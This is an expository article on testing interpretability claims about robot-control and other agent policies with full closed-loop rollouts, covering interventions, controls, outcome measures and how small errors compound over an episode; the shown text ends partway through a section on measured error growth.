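# Testing Interpretability Claims About AI Agents with Full Rollouts

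## Why agents need a different test from single predictions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, including which internal parts carry which information and how the rest of the network uses it. Most of its methods come from work on language models and image classifiers, where a researcher can check a claim by feeding in one input and looking at one output. Agents are harder to check because a robot controller or game-playing network acts many times, and each action changes the network's next input. A claim about its internals, for example that a certain layer represents which object the robot should fetch, can be correct for every input and still leave a researcher unable to predict where the arm will end up.

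*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a case of this in π0.5, a robot policy from Physical Intelligence that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. A simple classifier could identify the category of instruction from the network's internal activity with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the robot was told *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction (30 runs are too few to draw a conclusion from that difference). Someone who saw only the classifier result could easily have concluded that the policy follows its instructions. The instruction does have some effect, since the policy succeeds far less often when the instruction is blank.

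*Language2Drive* (2026), which is about driving models, offers a plausible explanation for why a network can take in an instruction well but barely use it. If every training scene comes with one expert trajectory and one sentence describing it, a network that learns by imitation can get the action right from the scene alone. An experiment in *LangForce* (2026) fits this explanation. A policy trained only on images, with the instructions masked, succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version with instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot arm made nearly the same motion when "fdsgfdsgsd" replaced the request to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the salad dressing was missing from the table, the arm still went to the usual spot and closed its gripper on air.

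### Policies, episodes and rollouts

A *policy* maps observations to actions. The term can mean the trained network alone or the network plus the rule for sampling from its output. An *observation* is what the policy receives at one step: camera images and joint positions for a robot, pixels for a game player, or the text so far for a language agent. It usually covers only part of the true state (a camera can't see behind a box), so many policies also use some past observations. An *action* is what the policy outputs. For π0.5 on a robot arm, an action is seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper.

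An *episode* runs from a starting state until the task is done or time runs out, and its *horizon* is the maximum number of steps allowed. A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy through an episode. The term also covers language agents. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for people who train language models, counts everything from the first prompt through tool use to the final score as one rollout.

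During a rollout, the policy works in a *closed loop* because its actions determine its later observations. In an *open loop*, researchers show the policy recorded observations, which its actions cannot change, and score its outputs. Open-loop testing takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the policy recovers from them.

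The difference is easiest to see in the two formulas that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, give for robot learning. Simplified to a single task, imitation training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o_t,a_t)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t}),\,a_t\big)\Big]$$

Here *D* is a set of human demonstrations, $o_{\le t}$ stands for the observations up to step *t*, $a_t$ is what the human did at that step, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for doing something else. What anyone wants from the robot, though, is a high value of

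$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t,a_t\sim\pi,\;\mu_0}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}g(s_t)\Big]$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states, *H* is the horizon, and $g(s)$ equals 1 if state *s* meets the goal and 0 otherwise. Since the simulator stops as soon as the goal holds, the sum comes to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *J* is simply the expected *success rate*, the share of rollouts in which the environment's own test says the task was done.

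The first formula averages over situations that a human demonstrator encountered, while the second averages over situations that the policy reaches through its own actions. If the arm drifts two centimetres off the demonstrated path, it may reach a state that appears nowhere in *D*, and the first formula does not penalize what it does there. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this as the first reason that open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree for self-driving cars. Another reason is that open-loop scores often penalize valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the left when the human driver passed it on the right.

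A *one-step measure* is any score computed from single forward passes on recorded inputs, where a forward pass is one run through the network from input to output. The classifier's 99% is a one-step measure, and so is validation loss, the error on recordings held back from training. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that policies with lower validation loss do not necessarily succeed more often on a real robot.

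### Reading activations and changing them

*Activations* are the numbers that each layer of a network computes. In the part of π0.5 that produces motion, each layer has 1,024 activations for each action it processes. A *mechanistic claim* is a statement about which activations or which component produces a behavior, and how.

A *probe* is a small model, often linear, that learns to predict some quantity from activations. A researcher might record the activations at a thousand steps, note at each step whether the gripper was holding something, fit the probe, and test it on new steps. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

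A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned set. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs on the robot policy OpenVLA that use about 64 of 32,768 features at a time. If one feature is active whenever the gripper nears an object, the label "approach" is still a guess.

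*Activation patching* copies activations from one forward pass into another. Suppose a policy runs twice on the same images, first with the instruction to use the left plate and then with the instruction to use the right plate. A researcher copies one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If the predicted motion shifts back towards the left plate, that layer carries information that affects the choice. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) did this with swapped directions like these in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*. *Activation injection* extends the method to a full rollout by replacing a policy's activations at every step with those recorded in another rollout.

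*Ablation* removes a component, direction or feature, usually by setting it to zero or projecting it out. For example, a researcher could set the supposed "approach" feature to zero and see whether the arm still reaches for things.

*Steering* adds or scales a direction or feature to push behavior a chosen way. Jin and colleagues multiply a feature's activity by a factor α, where 0 ablates the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and anything above 1 amplifies it. They add only the resulting difference back to the activations, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture. Setting α to 1.5 for an "approach" feature might make the arm reach sooner, or it might make the arm overshoot.

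Patching, injection, ablation and steering are all *interventions*, and so is a deliberate change to the input, such as the "do not" in the π0.5 case. Any edit to the activations disturbs the network to some degree, whatever its content, so careful studies include a *norm-matched random control*, an edit of the same size in a random direction. If the random edit has the same effect, the researcher has learned little about the feature.

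These tools are harder to use on robots than on language models. In a language model, a researcher can name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it or the words it promotes, and can see an edit's effect directly in the next word. A robot policy outputs motor commands, and a slightly different hand velocity could be noise or the start of a missed grasp. As Jin and colleagues point out, a meaningful outcome appears only after many correct steps.

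### Vision-language-action models

Many of the robot policies in this field are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor actions. In the usual design, as described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens, and a language-model backbone processes those tokens together with the instruction. In open models, the backbone typically has 2 to 7 billion parameters. Designs differ in how they turn the backbone's result into motion. OpenVLA's backbone outputs actions the same way it outputs words, using seven tokens per action, each of which picks one of 256 bins. Most current general-purpose VLAs add a smaller network, the *action expert*, which outputs continuous numbers. It commonly uses *flow matching*, which starts from random noise and adjusts it over several steps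 until it becomes a motion. In π0.5 and in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the expert has access to the images and the instruction only through the backbone, so it can't use any information the backbone doesn't pass on.

Newer VLAs also produce a *chunk* of several future actions at once. The models below recur in the interpretability literature. Grant and colleagues use ACT, which takes no language input, as a control.

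| Model | Parameters | How it produces actions | Actions at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | Discrete tokens | 1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | Direct prediction of continuous values | 8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | Flow matching | 16 |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | Flow matching | 50 |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | Flow matching | 50 |
| ACT | 80 million | Variational autoencoder | 100 |

A policy that outputs actions in chunks can take many actions between observations. A robot that carried out all 50 actions in each chunk would make only six observations in a 300-step episode. An intervention on one forward pass would then affect many movements before a new observation could correct its effect.

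### The LIBERO tasks

LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu and colleagues built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and it is now a common benchmark for VLAs. Each task comes with a written instruction, 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm remotely, and a goal stated as logical conditions, such as one object being inside another. The episode ends in success once all the conditions hold.

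The tasks fall into four suites. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must always put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their positions. LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up; *TGRPO* (2025) lists its instructions, such as putting the alphabet soup, the cream cheese or the ketchup in the basket. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes only what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-100 mixes these kinds of variation, and researchers often use its ten long tasks separately as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

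The choice of suite matters for claims about language. In LIBERO-Goal, the opening scene is much the same for every task, so a policy has little besides the instruction to indicate which task to do. Grant and colleagues found that with a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds in 96% of episodes on LIBERO-Object but in only 12% on LIBERO-Goal. A researcher who had tried only one of the two suites would have badly misjudged how much this policy depends on language.

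### Rollouts as the standard

Researchers should therefore judge mechanistic claims about agents by rollouts. Someone who thinks a feature makes the arm approach objects should change that feature, run the policy for whole episodes, and see whether the approaching changes. Grant and colleagues adopt this rule in their own work: "we use rollouts as our ground truth for any claims about mechanism". Probes and SAEs are still useful for finding candidates, but a feature counts as a mechanism only once interventions in rollouts confirm it.

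A good study can provide causal evidence without rollouts. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's long tasks, corrupted the instructions in five ways, and patched activations inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Reversing a direction word strongly affected the predicted actions, while naming an object that wasn't in the scene had surprisingly little effect. This evidence is causal because the researchers intervened instead of only reading activations. But they scored every prediction against the original demonstration, and they say their results show whether and where language influences the action, "not whether it is interpreted correctly". They suggest closed-loop rollouts as one way to test that.

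Watching full episodes without intervening would not be enough either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studies robot policies that write out their reasoning before they act. It distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, which can be assessed from observed traces alone, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires interventions on the intermediate steps. The proposal calls for intervening on the agent's internals and running a full episode in the same test.

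"Ground truth" here therefore means only what the agent does when someone intervenes on it, which may not identify the mechanism. If the arm stops reaching after a researcher zeroes the "approach" feature, the feature may have driven the reaching, or the edit may have disrupted the arm's control in general. The success rate drops in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

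## How a claim about internals becomes a prediction about episodes

To get past this ambiguity, a researcher needs a prediction that would come out differently if the claim were false. That usually means naming a rival explanation first and then finding an intervention that should lead to different episodes depending on which explanation is right. The whole test has five steps:

1. State the claim and a rival explanation.
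2. Work out what whole episodes should look like under each.
3. Choose an intervention, including where in the network it acts, how strong it is and how long it lasts.
4. Run edited and unedited rollouts from the same starting states.
5. Compare an outcome chosen before the runs.

Grant and colleagues took this approach to a known weakness of VLAs, which often fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. π0.5 might represent the task and locate the object, or it might repeat a path to where the object stood in training. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in ordinary episodes, because the object is nearly always in its training position. So they recorded π0.5's activations during one task and injected them while it was running in a different scene with a different instruction. They reasoned that π0.5 would adapt its movements to the new scene if it had a concept of the task,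 and would retrace the old path if it was repeating coordinates.

### What different claims predict

Researchers make claims of different strength about the same representation, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What should happen if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Train a probe | The probe works; nothing follows about episodes |
| The policy uses it | Change its content | Behavior changes to match the new content |
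| It is necessary for a behavior | Remove it | The behavior disappears |
| It is sufficient for a behavior | Add it where it was absent | The behavior appears |
| It serves a goal or plan | Change it, then move the target or block the route | The agent acts differently to reach the same end |

A feature can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient to produce it. Jin and colleagues tested one feature of π0.5 on the task of putting a bowl on a stove. When they set the feature to zero, the arm lifted the bowl 14 cm less than usual and failed in all 30 episodes, so the feature seems necessary. But when they gave the policy an unrelated instruction and amplified the feature, the bowl rose no higher than it did without the edit. However, as Grant and colleagues point out, multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero, so a test of sufficiency should add to the feature's activation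 instead of scaling it.

Grant and colleagues ran this kind of test on whole instructions. When they replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 under the true instruction. Adding a single direction to the activations early in the vision-language backbone raised the count to 113. This is good evidence that the direction is sufficient to produce the behavior, but only in that scene, because they computed it from rollouts of the same task there.

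Claims about goals are the hardest to test because a goal and a habit produce the same behavior until circumstances change. If some activations represent the goal of getting the cup, the arm should still reach the cup after someone moves it. A plan also covers later steps, so changing it early in an episode should change particular moves many steps afterwards.

### The quantity to estimate

All of these tests compare two averages:

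$$\Delta_Y=\mathbb{E}\big[Y(\tau)\mid do(I)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Y(\tau)\big]$$

Here τ is the *trajectory*, the full sequence of states, observations and actions in a rollout. *Y* turns the trajectory into a number, and *do(I)* means the researcher applied the intervention *I*. Both expectations average over starting states and any randomness in the policy and environment. If *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\Delta_Y$ is the change in the success rate. If *Y* is the greatest height a bowl reaches, $\Delta_Y$ is the change in the average of that height, in centimetres.

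To estimate $\Delta_Y$, researchers run the policy with and without the edit from the same starting states and average the differences in $Y$. Matching the starts prevents a batch of hard layouts from looking like an effect of the edit.

Matching the starting state may not be enough for policies that use flow matching, because they also draw random noise for every chunk of actions. Grant and colleagues found that injected activations contain a correction for the noise of the run they came from. The policy reproduced the original action exactly when given that run's noise, but two fresh draws produced errors of 2.18 and 3.73, both larger than the action itself, which had a size of 1.03. They therefore reused the original noise on their physical robot, but their simulated runs contain this error.

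The choice of starting states also affects what $\Delta_Y$ means. In one timing experiment, Jin and colleagues used only starts from which the unedited policy had succeeded. An edit can't raise the success rate on such starts, and if the noise differs between runs, even an unedited rerun might sometimes fail. With their control edit, which zeroed a random feature for 30 steps, the policy succeeded in 91.7% of runs. Without unedited reruns, it's hard to tell how much of the 8.3% failure rate came from the edit.

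### Holding history fixed or regenerating it

A researcher can also ask a narrower question: how does the edit change the next action when everything before it stays the same? For a recorded history $h_t$, the *fixed-history effect* is

$$\delta(h_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[a_t\mid h_t,\,do(I)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[a_t\mid h_t\big]$$

Measuring it requires only forward passes on recordings, not a simulator. $\Delta_Y$, by contrast, is a *regenerated effect*, or total effect. Once the edit changes an action, the environment and the policy produce a new history from that point on. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) makes the same separation for language models that play repeated games.

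A two-step example shows how much the two effects can differ. Suppose a gripper approaches a mug, and the grasp succeeds if the hand ends up within 2.5 cm of the mug's centre line. Let *x* be the hand's sideways offset in centimetres, starting at 0. On the line, the unedited policy moves straight ahead. Off the line, where it has no demonstrations to copy, suppose it drifts further out by 2*x*. The edit adds 1 cm to every sideways move.

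| | Sideways move at step 1 | Sideways move at step 2 | Final offset | Grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited run | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | Succeeds |
| Edited, history held fixed | 1 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm if added up | Should succeed |
| Edited, history regenerated | 1 cm | 3 cm | 4 cm | Fails |

With the history held fixed, the policy receives an offset of 0 at both steps, so the edit changes each move by 1 cm, and the total of 2 cm is within the tolerance. In the regenerated run, the first move leaves the hand 1 cm off the line. The policy receives this offset, so its second move is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 cm, and the hand ends 4 cm off. The success rate falls from 100% to 0%, although the edit changes the action by at most 1 cm for any given history.

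Half of the final offset comes from the policy's reaction to its own first move. If the policy instead corrected its offset by moving −*x*, the second move would be −1 + 1 = 0, and the hand would end only 1 cm off.

### Where, how strongly and for how long

An edit can affect behavior only if later computation uses the edited values. π0.5 discards the output of the last layer of its vision-language backbone, so Jin and colleagues left that layer out of their experiments.

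An edit near the output can change a policy's behavior without showing what earlier layers represent. Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, and by their measure the policy followed the other task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. But when the noise is copied too, this injection reproduces the original actions exactly, so the new scene can't influence them. The arm would retrace the old path whether or not earlier layers represented the task. Injecting into earlier layers would be a better test, because later layers could still respond to the new scene.

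Varying the strength can show what kind of effect an edit has. Grant and colleagues mixed the live and injected activations in different proportions, with 35 episodes for each:

| Injected share | Episodes that followed the injected task | Episodes that completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 25% | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 50% | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 75% | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
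| 100% | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

They conclude that the injection biases the motion more and more as its strength increases, since a switch that needed full strength would have had no effect at 50%. But the effect jumps steeply between 25% and 50%, so a threshold in that range could also explain the results. At 25%, the edit already spoiled many episodes but redirected few, so a researcher who tested only that strength might have concluded that the activations carry nothing specific to a task.

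How long an ablation lasts also matters, and its effect differs between models. Jin and colleagues zeroed a feature in π0.5's action expert during windows they had chosen using unedited rollouts. Success averaged 71.1% when they zeroed it for the last 30 steps, 58.3% for 30 earlier steps, and 16.7% for the whole rollout. They picked the earlier window because the feature was most active there, so timing isn't the only difference. In GR00T N1.5, by contrast, Grant and colleagues found that ablating features only early in the episode lowered success by 29.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 30.5 points from ablating them throughout.

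### Controls

Each of the usual controls helps to rule out a different uninteresting explanation.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No-op hook | Runs the editing code but writes back the original activations | The code itself changes behavior |
| Norm-matched random direction | Makes an edit of the same size in a random direction | Any disturbance of this size would do the same |
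| Another task's edit | Applies an edit built for a different task | Any edit built from real activations would do the same |
| Off-target task | Applies the edit during a task that it should not affect | The edit damages a skill that many tasks share |

A *hook* is code that reads or replaces activations during a forward pass. Grant and colleagues confirmed that their hooks left the actions unchanged when they wrote back the original values. But this check can't show that a real edit would affect the output. When they injected another task's activations into ACT, no number in its output changed, so they acknowledge that ACT provides no evidence about transfer between tasks. Edits that replace activations with an SAE's reconstruction also need a control in which the researcher inserts the reconstruction without changing any feature. For OpenVLA's layer 31, Jin and colleagues found that this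 alone lowered success from 68.0% to 34.8%.

The random direction is probably the most informative control, because it often reduces success sharply. In Grant and colleagues' 200 episodes with random injections, π0.5's success rate fell from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to 0% on LIBERO-Object. But the arm's actions were closer to the source task in only 45.5% of episodes, which is about chance. The drop in success was therefore weak evidence of what the injected activations contained, and the direction of movement was much more useful.

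Jin and colleagues compared edits of matched size in π0.5's action expert. Suppressing their selected feature lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 77.0%, while a push along the best-scoring of 64 random directions lowered it to 89.0%. An edit along a direction from principal component analysis, which doesn't use an SAE, lowered it to 79.5%. Much of the drop therefore depends little on the particular feature. Lorè and colleagues had no random control for their ablations in regenerated play, so they claim only that behavior is sensitive to removing the component.

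A random direction may be too weak a control, because it doesn't resemble anything the network normally computes. A direction built for another task is a more realistic control. In the experiment with filler instructions, the correct direction produced the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, a random direction in 6, and another task's direction in 2.

The off-target control tests whether an effect is specific to a task. Jin and colleagues picked features from particular events in LIBERO's long tasks and suppressed each one in its own task and in a different one. In OpenVLA, the success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original tasks and 17.3 on the others. In π0.5, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. These features probably take part in movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

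### Choosing an outcome

The success rate is convenient because the environment computes it, but it misses any change in behavior that doesn't affect whether the task succeeds. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature in each of two bowl tasks, the arm lifted the bowl 6.1 and 7.2 cm higher on average and still succeeded every time. A physical quantity such as height is a better outcome to measure for a claim about how a robot moves. In OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues also measured how far the hand strayed from its path in the unedited run. Even where both runs succeeded, the average deviation was 4.47 cm for features they had selected and 1.84 cm for random ones.

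For claims about which task a policy is carrying out, trajectory similarity is more useful. Grant and colleagues check at each step whether the edited action is closer in direction to the injected task's action or the instructed task's. They leave out near-ties and report the share of the remaining steps that are closer to the injected task. For the policy X-VLA this share was 99.8%, but 60% of the steps were near-ties, and including them lowered it to 39.5%. For GR00T N1.5 it was 57.0% when they compared actions and 6.7% when they compared hand velocity, with ties included. They publish all of these figures, but someone who chose a measure after seeing the results could report a strong effect or hardly any.

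Step-by-step measures can also disagree with measures of the whole path. Dynamic time warping compares two paths while allowing one to run faster than the other. On 24 episodes of LIBERO's long tasks, this method found π0.5's path closer to the injected task's path in 45.8% of episodes, while comparing the direction of its actions gave 95.8%. Grant and colleagues attribute the gap to injected runs ending early, which makes them look more like the shorter of the two paths.

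Another option is to count events, such as attempted grasps. Lorè and colleagues use the share of rounds in which an agent changes its move from the previous round. The average frequency of each move would not show these changes, since it can stay constant while every agent alternates.

### Interventional consistency

So far, each test has compared behavior with and without one edit. A good explanation should also predict the results of many different interventions. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) turns this requirement into a formal criterion for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

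The method perturbs a policy's actions and leaves its activations alone. At each step, it adds a small random shift to the action the policy picks before the environment receives it. Data from many episodes show how shifts at different times affect the *return*, the total reward in an episode. The method then fits a simple two-variable causal model in which the return *Y* depends linearly on a single learned cause *Z*, plus noise.

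Two learned functions connect the full episode to this model. One, written here as *f*, summarizes an episode as values of *Z* and *Y*. The other, *g*, converts a set of action shifts *i* into a shift of *Z*. *Interventional consistency* means that

$$f_{\#}\big[P^{(i)}\big]=Q^{(g(i))}$$

On the left side, $P^{(i)}$ is the distribution of full episodes under the shifts *i*, and $f_{\#}$ converts it into the distribution of their summaries. The right side is the distribution that the simple model predicts after the corresponding shift of *Z*. Perturbing the real system and then summarizing it should give the same result as summarizing it first and then perturbing the summary. Exact equality is rarely achievable, so Kekić and colleagues minimize the average mismatch over many shifts. They make the shifts about large enough that the policy's performance starts to drop, so the effects are measurable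 but the policy still behaves mostly as usual.

To keep the explanation readable, they build *f* as a sum of contributions from each variable at each time step, which they can plot. In a task where a policy must swing a pendulum upright, they found that one policy earned more reward when swinging clockwise, although the task is symmetric. Average rewards from starts on either side confirmed this. According to the fitted model for another policy, more negative torque late in the episode would help. That policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and had to swing it all the way round again. In simulated table tennis, low returns were associated with swinging the arm forward too early.

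Kekić and colleagues also prove that, for a class of systems with additive noise, an exactly consistent summary, if one exists, is unique up to scaling and a constant. A real policy may not meet those conditions. The shifts come after the network has chosen its action, so the fitted model can show which behavior affects the return but can't identify the activations that produce that behavior.

The same criterion could apply to activations. A researcher who claims that a feature controls how high the arm lifts could fit a simple model to the results at some edit strengths and check its predictions at others. A straight-line model would fail this check for the stove feature that Jin and colleagues tested. Compared with no edit, the bowl rose 14.1 cm less with the feature at zero, 0.5 cm less at half its normal strength, 0.9 cm more at one and a half times normal strength, and 0.6 cm more at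 double.

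## How small errors grow or die out over an episode

In the gripper example, an edit that moved the hand 1 cm per step ruined the grasp if the policy drifted away from the centre line, but did no harm if the policy corrected itself. Real episodes can last hundreds of steps, so the policy's reaction to its own errors often matters more than the size of the edit.

### When every mistake is fatal

Suppose a policy has a fixed chance *p* of making a fatal mistake at each step, whatever happened before. Its chance of getting through *T* steps is $(1-p)^T$. With *p* at 1%, it fails in 63% of 100-step episodes and 95% of 300-step episodes. To succeed in 90% of 300-step episodes, it would need a *p* of about 0.035%.

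Small changes in *p* therefore have large effects. If an edit raises *p* from 0.1% to 0.2%, the success rate over 300 steps falls from 74% to 55%. A researcher scoring single actions would need tens of thousands of them to detect the same change reliably.

Some tasks for language agents come close to this case. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) built a game called ListWorld, in which an agent must shorten a list by deleting elements from left to right and can't undo a wrong deletion. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this and two other games. In some cases, the models almost never finished the task even though more than 60% of their actions were optimal. That isn't surprising, since an agent with a 60% chance of being right at each step has only a 0.6% chance of getting ten steps right in a row.

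In most tasks, though, a mistake isn't fatal straight away. It puts the policy in an unfamiliar state, where further mistakes become more likely.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a policy that learns by copying an expert. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If *C* is the expected total cost of an episode and π\* is the expert, then

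$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because *T* enters twice. The policy has *T* chances to make its first mistake, so the probability that it ever makes one is at most *T*ε. After that mistake, it may be in states that the expert never visited, where ε puts no limit on what it does. It could then incur the full cost at every remaining step, for up to *T* steps. With 300 steps and an ε of 0.01%, the bound allows an extra cost of 9, whereas isolated mistakes that cost 1 each would add only 0.03. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the extra cost does grow with the square of *T* in some problems.

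The success rate is less sensitive than this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the bound as the error rate times the horizon times the range of the total reward. That range can be as large as *T* when rewards add up over the episode, but it is only 1 when the episode is scored only as a success or failure. The success rate can therefore fall by at most *T*ε, or 30 percentage points for an ε of 0.1% over 300 steps. A quantity that accumulates, such as the time the arm spends off its path, can grow with *T*².

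Foster and colleagues also prove that a common training loss can keep the number of demonstrations a policy needs from growing with episode length. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen the gap between the policy and the expert. But the guarantee applies to the policy that training produces, so it doesn't cover the different policy a researcher creates by editing activations afterwards.

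Ross and colleagues introduced a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to teach a policy what to do after its own mistakes:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of these policies has an extra cost of about *uT*ε, where ε is now measured on states that the learned policies visit. Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If mistakes are permanent, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the extra cost can again grow with *T*².

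### Averaging over the edited policy's own states

The proof of this guarantee uses an identity that researchers call the *performance difference lemma*. It holds for any two policies, so it also applies to an unedited policy π and its edited version $\pi_I$. With *J* as the success rate again,

$$J(\pi_I)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim d^{\,t}_{\pi_I}}\big[Q^{\pi}_t(s_t,\pi_I)-V^{\pi}_t(s_t)\big]$$

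Here $V^{\pi}_t(s_t)$ is the chance of success if the unedited policy finishes the episode from state $s_t$. $Q^{\pi}_t(s_t,\pi_I)$ is the chance of success if the edited policy chooses one action there and the unedited policy then finishes. The difference is the effect of a single edited action. The lemma averages this effect over $d^{\,t}_{\pi_I}$, the distribution of states at step *t* when the edited policy has acted from the start. (If the policy uses past observations, $s_t$ has to include them.)

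We can see why this is true by imagining hybrid runs in which the edited policy acts for the first *t* steps and the unedited policy does the rest. The run is unedited when *t* = 0 and fully edited when *t* = *T*. Each term in the sum is the difference in success rate between two neighbouring hybrids, so the intermediate success rates cancel, leaving only the difference between the fully edited and unedited runs.

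The distribution of states matters for interpretability because a test on recorded states can find no effect from a feature that the policy needs. Suppose a feature brings the hand back whenever it strays from its path. The demonstrations contain almost no straying, so the feature is inactive in them, and zeroing it changes none of the predicted actions. In a rollout with the feature zeroed, however, small errors go uncorrected and the grasp fails.

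The lemma also shows that equal changes in action can have very unequal effects on success. In the gripper example, the first of the two equal pushes accounts for the whole loss. After it, even the unedited policy would have drifted to 3 cm and missed the mug, so the second push did not reduce success any further.

A researcher would still need rollouts of the edited policy after swapping the two policies in the formula. The average would then be over the unedited policy's states, but *Q* and *V* would describe how the edited policy finishes the episode, and estimating them would require running it.

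An experiment in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) supports measuring error on the states a policy visits. Park and Levine trained several policies for a simulated robot arm on the same information, changing only how they scaled the inputs. The policies had almost identical errors on held-out demonstrations but very different success rates. The researchers then took the states each policy reached and compared the policy's actions there with those of the script that had produced the demonstrations. Error on these states tracked success better than error on the held-out demonstrations did, though still imperfectly.

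People can also change which states a policy visits. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) studied household robots that help without instructions. Earlier methods had done well when tested against fixed records of human behavior, but they did much worse when a simulated person adapted to the robot, and some then created more work than they saved.

### When feedback hides a real effect

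Feedback can also make an effect disappear. Let $x_t$ be the hand's offset from its intended path, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b$$

where *b* is the push that the edit adds at each step, and *a* is the share of the existing offset that remains after the environment and the policy have both responded. If the hand starts on the path and *b* is 1 cm, the offset develops like this:

| Value of *a* | Existing offset | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
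|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves each step | 1 cm | 1.5 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 1 | Stays the same | 1 cm | 2 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.5 | Grows by half each step | 1 cm | 2.5 cm | 13.2 cm | 113 cm |

If the task tolerates an offset of 2.5 cm, the policy in the top row always succeeds, so the edit doesn't change the success rate even though it pushes the hand at every step. In the bottom row, an edit of 1 mm would put the hand 11 cm off after ten steps.

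Errors can grow as they do in the bottom row even if the environment damps every disturbance. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study motor commands that can take any value, so a learned command almost never matches the expert's exactly. They prove that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon in such an environment, even if the expert acts smoothly, because the learned policy's slightly wrong reactions can destabilize a stable system. In one simulation, sending no commands at all eventually worked better than any learned policy, because the initial errors didn't build up. Sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent exponential growth, and policies that output chunks of actions were less affected by it in their simulations.

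In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) construct a worst case in which the error doubles at every step, growing by a factor of about a million over 20 steps. They prove that if the policy predicts well ten steps ahead, acting in chunks of ten actions reduces the worst-case factor to roughly 121, ignoring constants.

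### What happens in robot policies

Measured growth is far slower than this worst case. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) sampled thousands of states from twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each state, Goyal added a random error about as large as the policy's usual error to one action, then tracked how far the run strayed from an undisturbed copy. In one version, the robot replayed the remaining actions without reacting, and the tasks' median growth rates correspond to the deviation growing by 15% to 87% over 24 steps.

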